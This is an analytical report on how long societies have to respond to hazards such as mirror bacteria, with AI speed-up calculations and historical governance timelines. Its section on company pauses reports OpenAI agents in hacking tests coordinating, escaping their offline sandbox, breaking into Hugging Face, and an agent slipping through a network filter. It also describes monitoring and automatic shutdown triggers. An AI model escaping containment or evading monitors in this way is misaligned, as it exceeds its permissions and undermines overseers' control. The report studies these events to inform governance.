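It is harder to say how much the estimate should change. A forecast based on current trends already assumes that biologists will keep reaching milestones, so a new milestone should shorten the forecast only if it came sooner than forecasters expected. The range of 10 to 30 years comes with no public schedule of milestones, so readers can't check whether July 2026 was early. Glickstein and colleagues gave the same range four months after the announcement. SpudCell probably makes the longest estimates somewhat less likely, because biologists have got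 past a step that had held them up. It is weaker evidence about the shortest estimates, which also depend on chemists making every mirror part.

The team is sharing its data and methods through a new nonprofit called Biotic, so other laboratories can start from SpudCell instead of repeating the work. This sharing may matter more over the next ten years than what the first version can do.

### The estimate with faster research

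The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of how much AI could shorten the range of 10 to 30 years. These calculations are an original illustration, not an expert forecast. They treat the range as the time the work would take at today's pace and assume that AI speeds up all of it except the non-compressible part. If a tenth of the time is non-compressible, a ten-year project has nine compressible years and one non-compressible year. Speeding up the compressible work 2x shortens the project to 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 years, and speeding it up 10x shortens the project to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years.

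| Non-compressible share | 2x | 10x | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 15 years | 1 to 3 years | No minimum |
| 10% | 5.5 to 16.5 years | 1.9 to 5.7 years | 1 to 3 years |
| 30% | 6.5 to 19.5 years | 3.7 to 11.1 years | 3 to 9 years |
| 50% | 7.5 to 22.5 years | 5.5 to 16.5 years | 5 to 15 years |

A tenfold speed-up with half the original time spent waiting gives the same result as a twofold speed-up with a tenth spent waiting. The 10 percent row is close to the hypothetical biology project described earlier, in which waiting took up 8 percent of the original time. But 10 percent may be too low, because that project lasted only three years and nobody has had to create a new kind of organism that quickly.

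The 10x column describes AI that does not yet exist for laboratory work. Current AI probably speeds up experiments at most twofold, though it speeds up theory and computation more. In the earlier ten-year example, where experiments took half the time, the speed-ups measured so far shortened the project to between 3.7 and 8.5 years. With the same mix of work, they would shorten a 30-year project to between 11 and 25.5 years.

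In a middle case, the project would take 20 years without AI, AI can't shorten 30 percent of that time, and it speeds up the rest by 4x. The project then takes 9.5 years. Each row below changes only one of these three assumptions, to show which matters most.

| Assumption changed | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 10 to 30 years | 4.8 to 14.3 years |
| Speed-up factor | 10x to 2x | 7.4 to 13 years |
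| Non-compressible share | 10% to 50% | 6.5 to 12.5 years |

The experts' own uncertainty has the largest effect, spreading the result over 9.5 years, compared with about six years for each of the other two assumptions.

This changes if the waiting takes a fixed number of years instead of a fixed share of the project. Suppose the experiments that AI can't speed up take three years, whether the whole project would have lasted 10 years or 30. If AI makes the rest of the work 10 times faster, the project takes 3.7 or 5.7 years, so a 20-year disagreement among experts shrinks to two years. With five years of waiting, it takes 5.5 or 7.5 years. If AI becomes very fast, the length of the unavoidable experiments matters more than the current disagreement about how long the project would take without AI.

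The experts' estimates may also already include some speed-up from AI, in which case applying another would count AI twice. If the experts who said ten years had assumed that AI would double the speed of nine-tenths of the work, the same project would take about 18 years without AI. A tenfold speed-up of that work would then cut the project to 3.5 years, not 1.9. Smith's remark suggests that most of them assumed less help than this, but the published estimates don't show how much they assumed.

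Two years have passed since the warning, so if the project was on schedule and AI begins to help only at the end of 2026, between 8 and 28 years of work remain. If a tenth of that time cannot be shortened, speeding up the rest 2x moves the original range of 2034–2054 to 2031–2042, and speeding it up 10x moves the range to 2028–2032. Reaching the 2028 date requires the most optimistic estimate of the difficulty, a speed-up far beyond anything measured in a biology laboratory, and a well-funded team already at work.

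### Stopped work and continuing work

According to the warning, no such team is known to exist. The projects that aimed to build mirror bacteria have ended or changed direction, which lengthens the gap because some of the necessary work would serve no other purpose. Some work may not have stopped, since Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, but they may be referring to projects that have since ended.

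Researchers are still working on precursors, partly because drugs made of mirror molecules could last longer in the body than ordinary ones. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that researchers had already built several basic mirror parts. It warned that further progress could make a mirror organism cheaper and easier to create, which might lead more groups to attempt it.

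Suppose a mirror bacterium requires 20 years of work, and other researchers will do 14 years of it for their own purposes. Only someone who wanted to build the bacterium would do the remaining six, so that work never begins if everyone observes the halt. But once the other 14 years of work are complete, a group that ignored the halt would need six years instead of 20, or 3.3 years if AI doubled the speed of 90% of the remaining work.

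Drug companies and university laboratories will use AI for the first 14 years of that work whether or not anyone asks it to help with a mirror bacterium. Even if an AI company refused every request that mentioned mirror life, its models would still bring the date closer by helping a chemist make a longer-lasting drug or a biologist keep a synthetic cell dividing past the fifth generation.

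## How long deliberation and governance have taken

The scientists' joint statement against creating mirror life came two months after the 2024 warning. The first firm government rule took 19 months, and after two years there is still no treaty. Responses to earlier hazards came in much the same order. Scientists agreed to restrain themselves within months or a few years, governments wrote their own rules in about two to five years, and most treaties took close to a decade or longer.

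To respond to a hazard, people have to agree that it is real, choose a measure, adopt it formally and then enforce it. These four stages overlap, so the dates that divide them below involve some judgement.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard of the plan and phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to get foreign DNA into bacteria. When Boyer described it at a conference that June, the audience voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* published the letter in September.

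The 1973 letter best marks the date of the warning, because it brought the concern to biologists generally. In July 1974, an academy committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the danger. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, turned their conclusions into guidelines.

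| Date | Step | Time since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| September 1973 | First letter | 0 |
| July 1974 | Second letter, start of the voluntary pause | 10 months |
| February 1975 | Asilomar conference | 17 months |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines | 2 years 9 months |

Counting from Pollack's telephone call, the pause took three years and the guidelines five.

Biologists could already do the worrying experiments when the first letter appeared, so the lead time was roughly zero. The response still worked because those biologists chose to wait. There were few of them, many knew one another, and most depended on a handful of public funders. The physicists of 1939 were also few, but they were competing for money and priority as a war approached, and their first attempt at secrecy failed.

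The guidelines were also easy to change. Congress debated laws on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so NIH could relax its own rules from 1979 as the danger came to seem smaller. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Rules that are easy to undo, as NIH's were, reduce the risk of acting early.

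Biologists have paused other work since. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a halt that bird flu researchers announced in 2012, after two groups had already found evidence that someone could create a more transmissible virus. The halt was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. Evans (2025) mentions a ban on research with embryos that combine human and animal cells, which ended in 2016.

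The bird flu case has also led to a long series of government rules. The United States issued policies on risky biological research in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, but the replacement took them more than 14 months.

### Ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in *Nature* how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Factories had already been making CFCs for decades, so any response would be late.

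| Date | Step | Time since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland's paper | 0 |
| October 1978 | US ban on making CFCs for most spray cans | 4 years 4 months |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs | 10 years 9 months |
| September 1987 | Countries agree the Montreal Protocol | 13 years 3 months |
| January 1989 | Protocol enters into force | 14 years 6 months |
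| January 1996 | Rich countries end nearly all production | 21 years 6 months |
| January 2010 | Developing countries do the same | 35 years 6 months |

The American ban came fairly quickly because the CFCs in spray cans had cheap substitutes. Those in refrigerators and foam did not, and European producers resisted wider limits. The threat also came to seem smaller. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered that estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. Then in May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica that none of the models had predicted. Governments agreed on binding cuts 28 months later.

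A hazard that nobody can build yet has caused no visible damage. If governments wait for such damage, as with the ozone hole, before they move from general concern to firm limits, they will act after the hazard becomes feasible to build.

### Weapons treaties and the EU AI Act

For the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, the times below run from each treaty's first formal proposal, because people already knew these weapons were dangerous. The EU AI Act, which covers many kinds of AI system, also had no single warning date.

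| Measure | Proposed | Agreed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9 years 6 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 6 years 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 29 years |
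| EU AI Act | April 2021 | December 2023 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |

In 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. The nuclear powers spent most of the next nine years arguing about how many inspections they would need to tell underground tests from earthquakes. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and settled the rest in about ten days.

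Provisions for checking compliance also help explain why the convention on chemical weapons took longer to negotiate than the one on biological weapons. Negotiators in Geneva took up both subjects in 1968, and Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first. The biological convention was in force within seven years, but it has no inspectors. The chemical convention lets inspectors into factories and military sites, and negotiators did not finish its text until September 1992. Cold War hostility explains part of the delay too, since the talks moved faster once American and Soviet relations improved in the late 1980s.

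A hazard can grow while people negotiate over it. Ireland proposed a nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1958, and France and China both tested their first nuclear weapons before countries signed it in 1968. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, halfway through the negotiations, and legislators had to write a new set of obligations for such models before they could agree on the Act.

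Applying the Act has also taken time since it entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine the developers of those models from August 2026. The main rules for high-risk systems were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

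### Mirror bacteria since December 2024

With mirror bacteria, the difficult part has been getting from agreement among scientists to a commitment by governments.

| Date | Step | Time since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | *Science* article and technical report | 0 |
| February 2025 | Statement at an Asilomar anniversary conference | 2 months |
| June 2025 | Paris conference | 6 months |
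| September 2025 | Manchester conference, National Academies workshop | 9 months |
| By February 2026 | A UNESCO committee recommends a moratorium | 14 months at most |
| March 2026 | UN advisory board's brief | 15 months |
| July 2026 | US government bars federal funding | 19 months |
| November 2026 | US policy due to take effect, RAND guide for policymakers | 23 months |

The meetings strengthened the norm against creating mirror life but added no rule. At the Paris conference, the chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee said that nobody should pursue research to create it. The Manchester meeting brought scientists and engineers together with policymakers, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025), and the organisers planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026. The National Academies held a two-day workshop, which, unlike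 their formal studies, does not seek a consensus or make recommendations. One participant thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. James Smith wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence.

In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment researchers found that agreement among scientists was growing, but that advocates still had to secure policy commitments. Ireland reports that several American funders refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium on direct attempts to create mirror life, which seemed to him "a simple ask".

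International bodies have mostly given advice. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) pointed governments to an existing voluntary framework for overseeing risky biology. A March 2026 brief, listed in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications*, called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. It also suggested a dedicated global forum to define red lines, according to a summary by the United Nations University.

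Two steps in the first half of 2026 came closer to diplomacy, though neither restricts what a laboratory may do. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from groups working on catastrophic biological risks, reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for national and international frameworks. The British government also committed to work on identifying and reducing the risks.

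The firmest measure so far seems to be the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways. The prohibited research includes creating mirror organisms, according to a footnote. Scientists who discover that their work is prohibited must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

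Officials added the footnote while they were already rewriting the policy on risky research because of the president's order, which concerned viruses and foreign laboratories. A separate rule on mirror organisms could have taken much longer, so the 19 months may be a poor guide to how fast the US government would act on a new hazard if it were not already revising a relevant policy.

A treaty could begin with the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids countries to develop any organism as a weapon but probably doesn't cover a mirror bacterium made for research. The convention's next review conference is likely in 2027, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern*. If someone proposed a new agreement there and it took as long as the convention itself, it would enter into force in about 2034, the earliest date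 in the experts' range. If it took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would enter into force in about 2039.

### Which stages take longest

People often blame slow responses on legislatures and ratification. In the dated cases, those formal steps took less time than deciding what to do.

| Case | Agreeing on the hazard | Choosing a measure | Adopting it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
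| Recombinant DNA | 10 months | 7 months | 16 months | At once in funded laboratories |
| Ozone | 10 years 9 months | 2 years 6 months | 15 months | 7 years in rich countries, 21 in others |
| Chemical weapons | Settled before 1968 | 24 years | 4 years 8 months | 26 years |
| EU AI Act | Largely settled before the proposal | 2 years 8 months | 8 months | 6 months for the first bans, 2 years for fines on model developers |

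For ozone, chemical weapons and the EU AI Act, formal adoption took a fifth or less of the total time before the rules took effect. If every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol on the day it signed, the rules would have taken effect 15 months sooner, but the response would still have taken more than 13 years. Recombinant DNA is the exception, because scientists agreed so quickly that NIH's drafting was the longest stage.

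For ozone, it is unclear when agreeing on the hazard ended and choosing a response began. American officials accepted the hazard well before 1985, and that year's Vienna Convention only marks when countries jointly recognised it. Using an earlier date would shorten the first stage and lengthen the second, but the two together would still take over 13 years.

Enforcement can take longer than all the earlier stages combined. The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons in July 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, partly because old munitions are slow to burn or neutralise safely. A ban on something that does not yet exist avoids this work because there are no stockpiles to destroy or factories to convert. Governments would only have to stop people from starting. A response to mirror bacteria could therefore be faster than the ozone response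 if governments act before the feasibility date.

Scientists largely agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but they have not settled which earlier step to rule out. Many suggest drawing the line at the mirror ribosome, a working mirror version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. WHO notes that some scientists see it as a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept its use outside cells to manufacture drugs, provided nobody put it into a cell. Drawing the line earlier gives more protection but also stops more useful chemistry.

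There is also no agreed test for when to decide. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people she consults think it is too early to make policy, and she asks what would show that it no longer is. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes a group, led by scientists and former officials from several countries, that was still preparing its recommendations in mid-2026. That November, almost two years after the warning, Glickstein and colleagues published their guide to give policymakers a shared set of facts before they discussed policy, which is work for the first stage.

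### What fits into a shorter lead time

The next table compares these response times with four possible lead times. An asterisk marks a time measured from a formal proposal instead of a warning, so the full response took longer. The figure for the US funding ban assumes it took effect in mid-November 2026, the schedule reported in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

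| Response | Time taken | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria: scientists' statement | 2 months | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Recombinant DNA: voluntary pause | 10 months | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Fission: secrecy among physicists | About 18 months | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Mirror bacteria: US funding ban | 23 months | Fits | Fits | Barely | No |
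| Recombinant DNA: NIH guidelines | 2 years 9 months | Fits | Fits | No | No |
| EU AI Act: first bans* | 3 years 9 months | Fits | Fits | No | No |
| Ozone: US spray-can ban | 4 years 4 months | Fits | Fits | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention* | 6 years 8 months | Fits | No | No | No |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty* | 9 years 6 months | Barely | No | No | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty* | 11 years 5 months | No | No | No | No |
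| Montreal Protocol | 14 years 6 months | No | No | No | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention* | About 29 years | No | No | No | No |

If the lead time had been five years instead of ten, none of the treaties in the table would have been finished in time. At two years, most of the government rules would also have been too late, and at six months only a statement by scientists would have been ready. Replacing the encryption that a quantum computer could break has taken longer than anything in the table.

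The shorter the lead time, the more a society has to rely on voluntary restraint. Restraint can work for a while, as it did with the recombinant DNA pause, which needed to last only seven months before the Asilomar conference replaced it with agreed precautions. A norm against making mirror bacteria might have to last for decades, through changes of government and as more laboratories learn how to make them. It would also have to hold in countries whose scientists never agreed to it. The Congressional Research Service points out that a moratorium in one country could encourage scientists to move to another.

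Treaties may take even longer than the table suggests, because it includes only those that succeeded. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, and more than 30 years later negotiators still had no text. Leaving out hazards that nobody foresaw similarly makes lead times look longer.

However, few of these negotiators were working to a deadline. Diplomats negotiated the 1963 test ban in ten days once their governments wanted a result, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole helped produce binding cuts in little more than two years. The table records how long people took, and a credible warning that only three years remained might have made them faster. It might also have made them settle for a narrower agreement, like the test ban.

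### Why a rule on paper is not yet protection

Even when in force, a funding ban can miss the person most likely to build the hazard. The US policy applies to scientists and institutions that receive federal money. It requires those institutions to report dangerous work that others pay for, but only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar procedures. The policy states that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Privately funded work is generally outside US oversight unless it involves listed germs or toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

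The ban on mirror organisms does not mention precursors, and the policy restricts purely computational research only when a country or institution of concern is involved. A company could therefore probably design a mirror ribosome with AI, make it for drug manufacturing and sell it without violating the policy.

Rules also need people and procedures to carry them out. Eight days after the policy came out, NIH wrote in the notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it was still working with other agencies to implement it. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees and name a responsible official. That deadline is 25 months after the warning about mirror bacteria, so a ban that only just meets a two-year lead time would take effect before some of the people who must apply it were in place.

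A second American measure is further from completion. On 5 November 2026 the White House announced that scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), NIST is responsible for writing the standards and tests. The requirement offers little protection until NIST has written them and suppliers have passed.

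Even a complete rule works only if someone notices when people break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president admitted this only in 1992. CFCs were easier to police because they can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly.

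A small laboratory growing bacteria leaves no such trace. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that any system of governance has to account for people who ignore its rules. With other dangerous technologies, further layers of protection can limit the damage these people do, but those layers might fail against mirror life.

Penalties also come too late for a hazard that can spread by itself. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison about a year after he announced the birth of the edited twins. The sentence may have deterred others, but it could not undo the edits. Losing five years of federal funding is a serious threat to a university biologist but means little to someone who never applied for any, and it would not contain a mirror bacterium that had already escaped.

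## Evidence on speeding up the response or slowing the hazard

Negotiators of past treaties had no help from AI, so future responses might be faster. Experiments since 2024 suggest that AI can help small groups find common ground or share what they know, but they don't suggest that it makes them decide sooner. In 2026 a leading AI company halted some of its own work within days, though no other company had to do the same. Societies can also try to delay a hazard by restricting its precursors, or prepare defences before it arrives.

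### AI-assisted deliberation

In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair. Patients, experts and advocates took part in repeated rounds of public consultation, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting formula. The process took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and ask whether AI could make such consultations more efficient.

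Their main example is the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree find common ground. It works in three steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings like votes in an election.
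3. The members rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised versions, and the members vote again.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after AI-mediated discussion but not after discussion without a mediator. An online assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the British population, gave similar results.

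The system wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But a full round with the system still took about 15 minutes, because people had to read, rank and write. If a human mediator spent five minutes on each of two statements, the round would take about 25 minutes, so AI would make it less than twice as fast. *Habermolt* (2026) describes the same limit in larger consultations, where an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

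Later experiments tested AI as a facilitator in live discussions, with mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew facts that the others did not, and the group could identify the right candidate only by combining them. The AI, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned hasty agreement. With its help, 56.5 percent of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6 percent without it.

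In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people, also in groups of three, divided real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having it, and they reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the outcome.

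The results may differ because the hiring task had a right answer, while dividing money among charities depends on what people value. Negotiations over a hazard involve both kinds of question. AI might help negotiators bring together what different specialists know about factual questions, such as whether a mirror bacterium could evade the immune system. It may do less to produce agreement on questions of value, such as how much useful chemistry to give up for safety.

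Neither experiment was a good test of speed, because Córdova and colleagues required at least five minutes of discussion and Parisi and colleagues allowed at most five. In the hiring task, groups sent similar numbers of messages and replied about as quickly with or without AI. Avoiding bad decisions may save more time than making decisions faster. For example, the United States has rewritten its policy on risky biological research several times since 2012, and a workable first version could have saved more time than shorter meetings.

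People also have to accept help from AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that they were less willing to join a deliberation if AI took part. Governments would have stronger reasons to be suspicious, since a rival's model might steer the talks as the facilitator steered donations.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more ambitious use, in which AI delegates exchange their governments' secrets, negotiate a deal, report only the deal and delete the rest. This might help with disputes over inspections, which delayed both the test ban and the convention on chemical weapons. But each government would first have to be sure that the other side's delegate would delete the secrets it learned.

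### Company pauses and the White House accord

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking hacking tests that were supposed to keep them apart and offline. They coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many other jobs involving its new Astra model.

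A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filter on the 20th and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company had announced the wider pause by 26 September, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

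OpenAI could act this quickly because it owned the models, controlled the computers, and needed no new law or agreement from a competitor. But it also set the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

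The pauses covered only one company. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that competitors might find it hard to agree. President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

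On 29 September, companies made a broader commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to hire auditors before those standards exist.

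Three months from signature to a first deadline is fast for a government measure. But comparing the accord with earlier treaties makes the response look faster than it was, because people had warned about advanced AI for years before anyone signed it. The accord is also voluntary, and hiring an auditor commits a company to much less than stopping a profitable project would. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House would also let companies choose whether to take part in its framework for testing new models, and would keep that framework private.

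### Rules with preset triggers

Governments can also save time by adopting in advance a rule that takes effect only when a stated capability appears. Such a rule may be easier to accept than an immediate ban, because nobody has to stop anything yet, and it imposes little burden if the capability never arrives.

OpenAI already has rules of this kind. Its safety policy sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 7 August, the company determined that the model Astra might have reached that threshold, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI acted on what it called "preliminary evidence". This was sensible because waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model less closely monitored.

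Some triggers hardly involve people. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm.

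A computer can detect an internet connection, but a government would find it much harder to tell when AI has started to transform research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a "trigger point", such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Figures from Anthropic, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites, show how much depends on the definition:

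| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Anthropic's share on the first measure had passed 50 percent by May 2026, but its share on the second was only about 25 percent in August. If the second share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 50 percent in January 2027. A regulator that received a report every August would learn this seven months later.

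Regulators may not receive such figures. The paper finds that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI used inside companies or do not specify what companies must measure. It also describes an intelligence explosion only in general terms, as years of AI progress happening in months, and does not settle on a definition precise enough to detect one.

The paper estimates that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about 17 months of AI taking over all AI research. If governments waited for full automation before negotiating, they would have less than half the 39 months the EU AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that AI researchers multiply faster than new ideas become harder to find. In two of the three research areas behind the estimate, the range of plausible values also allows progress to slow down.

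Faster research also reduces the warning time a trigger provides. Suppose negotiators choose as the trigger a milestone that people would normally reach two years before the hazard becomes feasible. If AI makes the remaining work four times faster, the milestone leaves six months. A response that takes nine months to confirm and carry out would arrive three months late. An earlier milestone would allow more time, but it would also produce more false alarms, and governments might stop taking the trigger seriously.

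### Limits on precursors

Limits on precursors can lengthen the lead time. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning about mirror bacteria, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because crossing it even slightly would already put the world at risk. He thinks the line is easier to draw in mirror biology than in most cases, because mirror molecules are useful and pose little danger, while mirror bacteria would be very dangerous and of little use. Oehm has a stake in where the line is drawn, since he co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins.

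One proposal would let DNA manufacturers sell mirror DNA containing a few genes, but not a whole mirror genome or a large part of one. Manufacturers could check an order's length fairly easily, though a determined group might try to join short pieces together.

In the earlier example, making a mirror bacterium takes 20 years of work. Other researchers do 14 of those years anyway, which leaves six for a group that ignores the halt. If a limit prevented the last five of the 14, the group would have 11 years of work to do. If AI doubled the speed of 90 percent of the work, the group would need 6.1 years with the limit and 3.3 without it. The limit would then delay the group by less than three years, compared with five at today's pace.

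Funders can refuse to support a project without waiting for a legislature to act, as several American funders have done with mirror life. Such refusals matter more when a project is expensive. Creating a mirror bacterium might cost $500 million to $1 billion, and few organisations could replace public funding on that scale. If AI cut the cost to $20 million, many more private backers could afford it.

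Early limits also have drawbacks. A mirror ribosome could make mirror-image drugs easier to manufacture, so a rule against building one might deprive patients of useful treatments. If sceptics such as David Perrin are right that mirror bacteria would be much less dangerous than drug-resistant germs, patients would lose those treatments for little gain in safety. Safeguards on AI research have drawbacks too. OpenAI says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays", and estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

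A harder problem is that an early rule may target the wrong precursor. In 2011, regulators worried about gene drives would probably have restricted the natural cutting enzymes that laboratories were trying to redirect. The first drive of the new kind used CRISPR instead, so the rule might have slowed malaria research without delaying the hazard. Regulators could avoid this by banning the result, however it is produced, but then the rule would apply only at the final step. One compromise is to ban the result now and restrict precursors as experts learn which ones matter, if officials can update the rules quickly.

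Slowing AI development would delay many hazards at once, including ones nobody has foreseen, so it would not require identifying the right precursor. It would also delay medicines and defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rules to slow AI would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they could simply give an advantage to countries that ignored them.

They also suggest that the leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down safely during the most dangerous period. It could promise to share the benefits to discourage others from racing. The leading country would probably not use its advantage this way. Trump cited protecting the American lead over China as a reason not to slow down.

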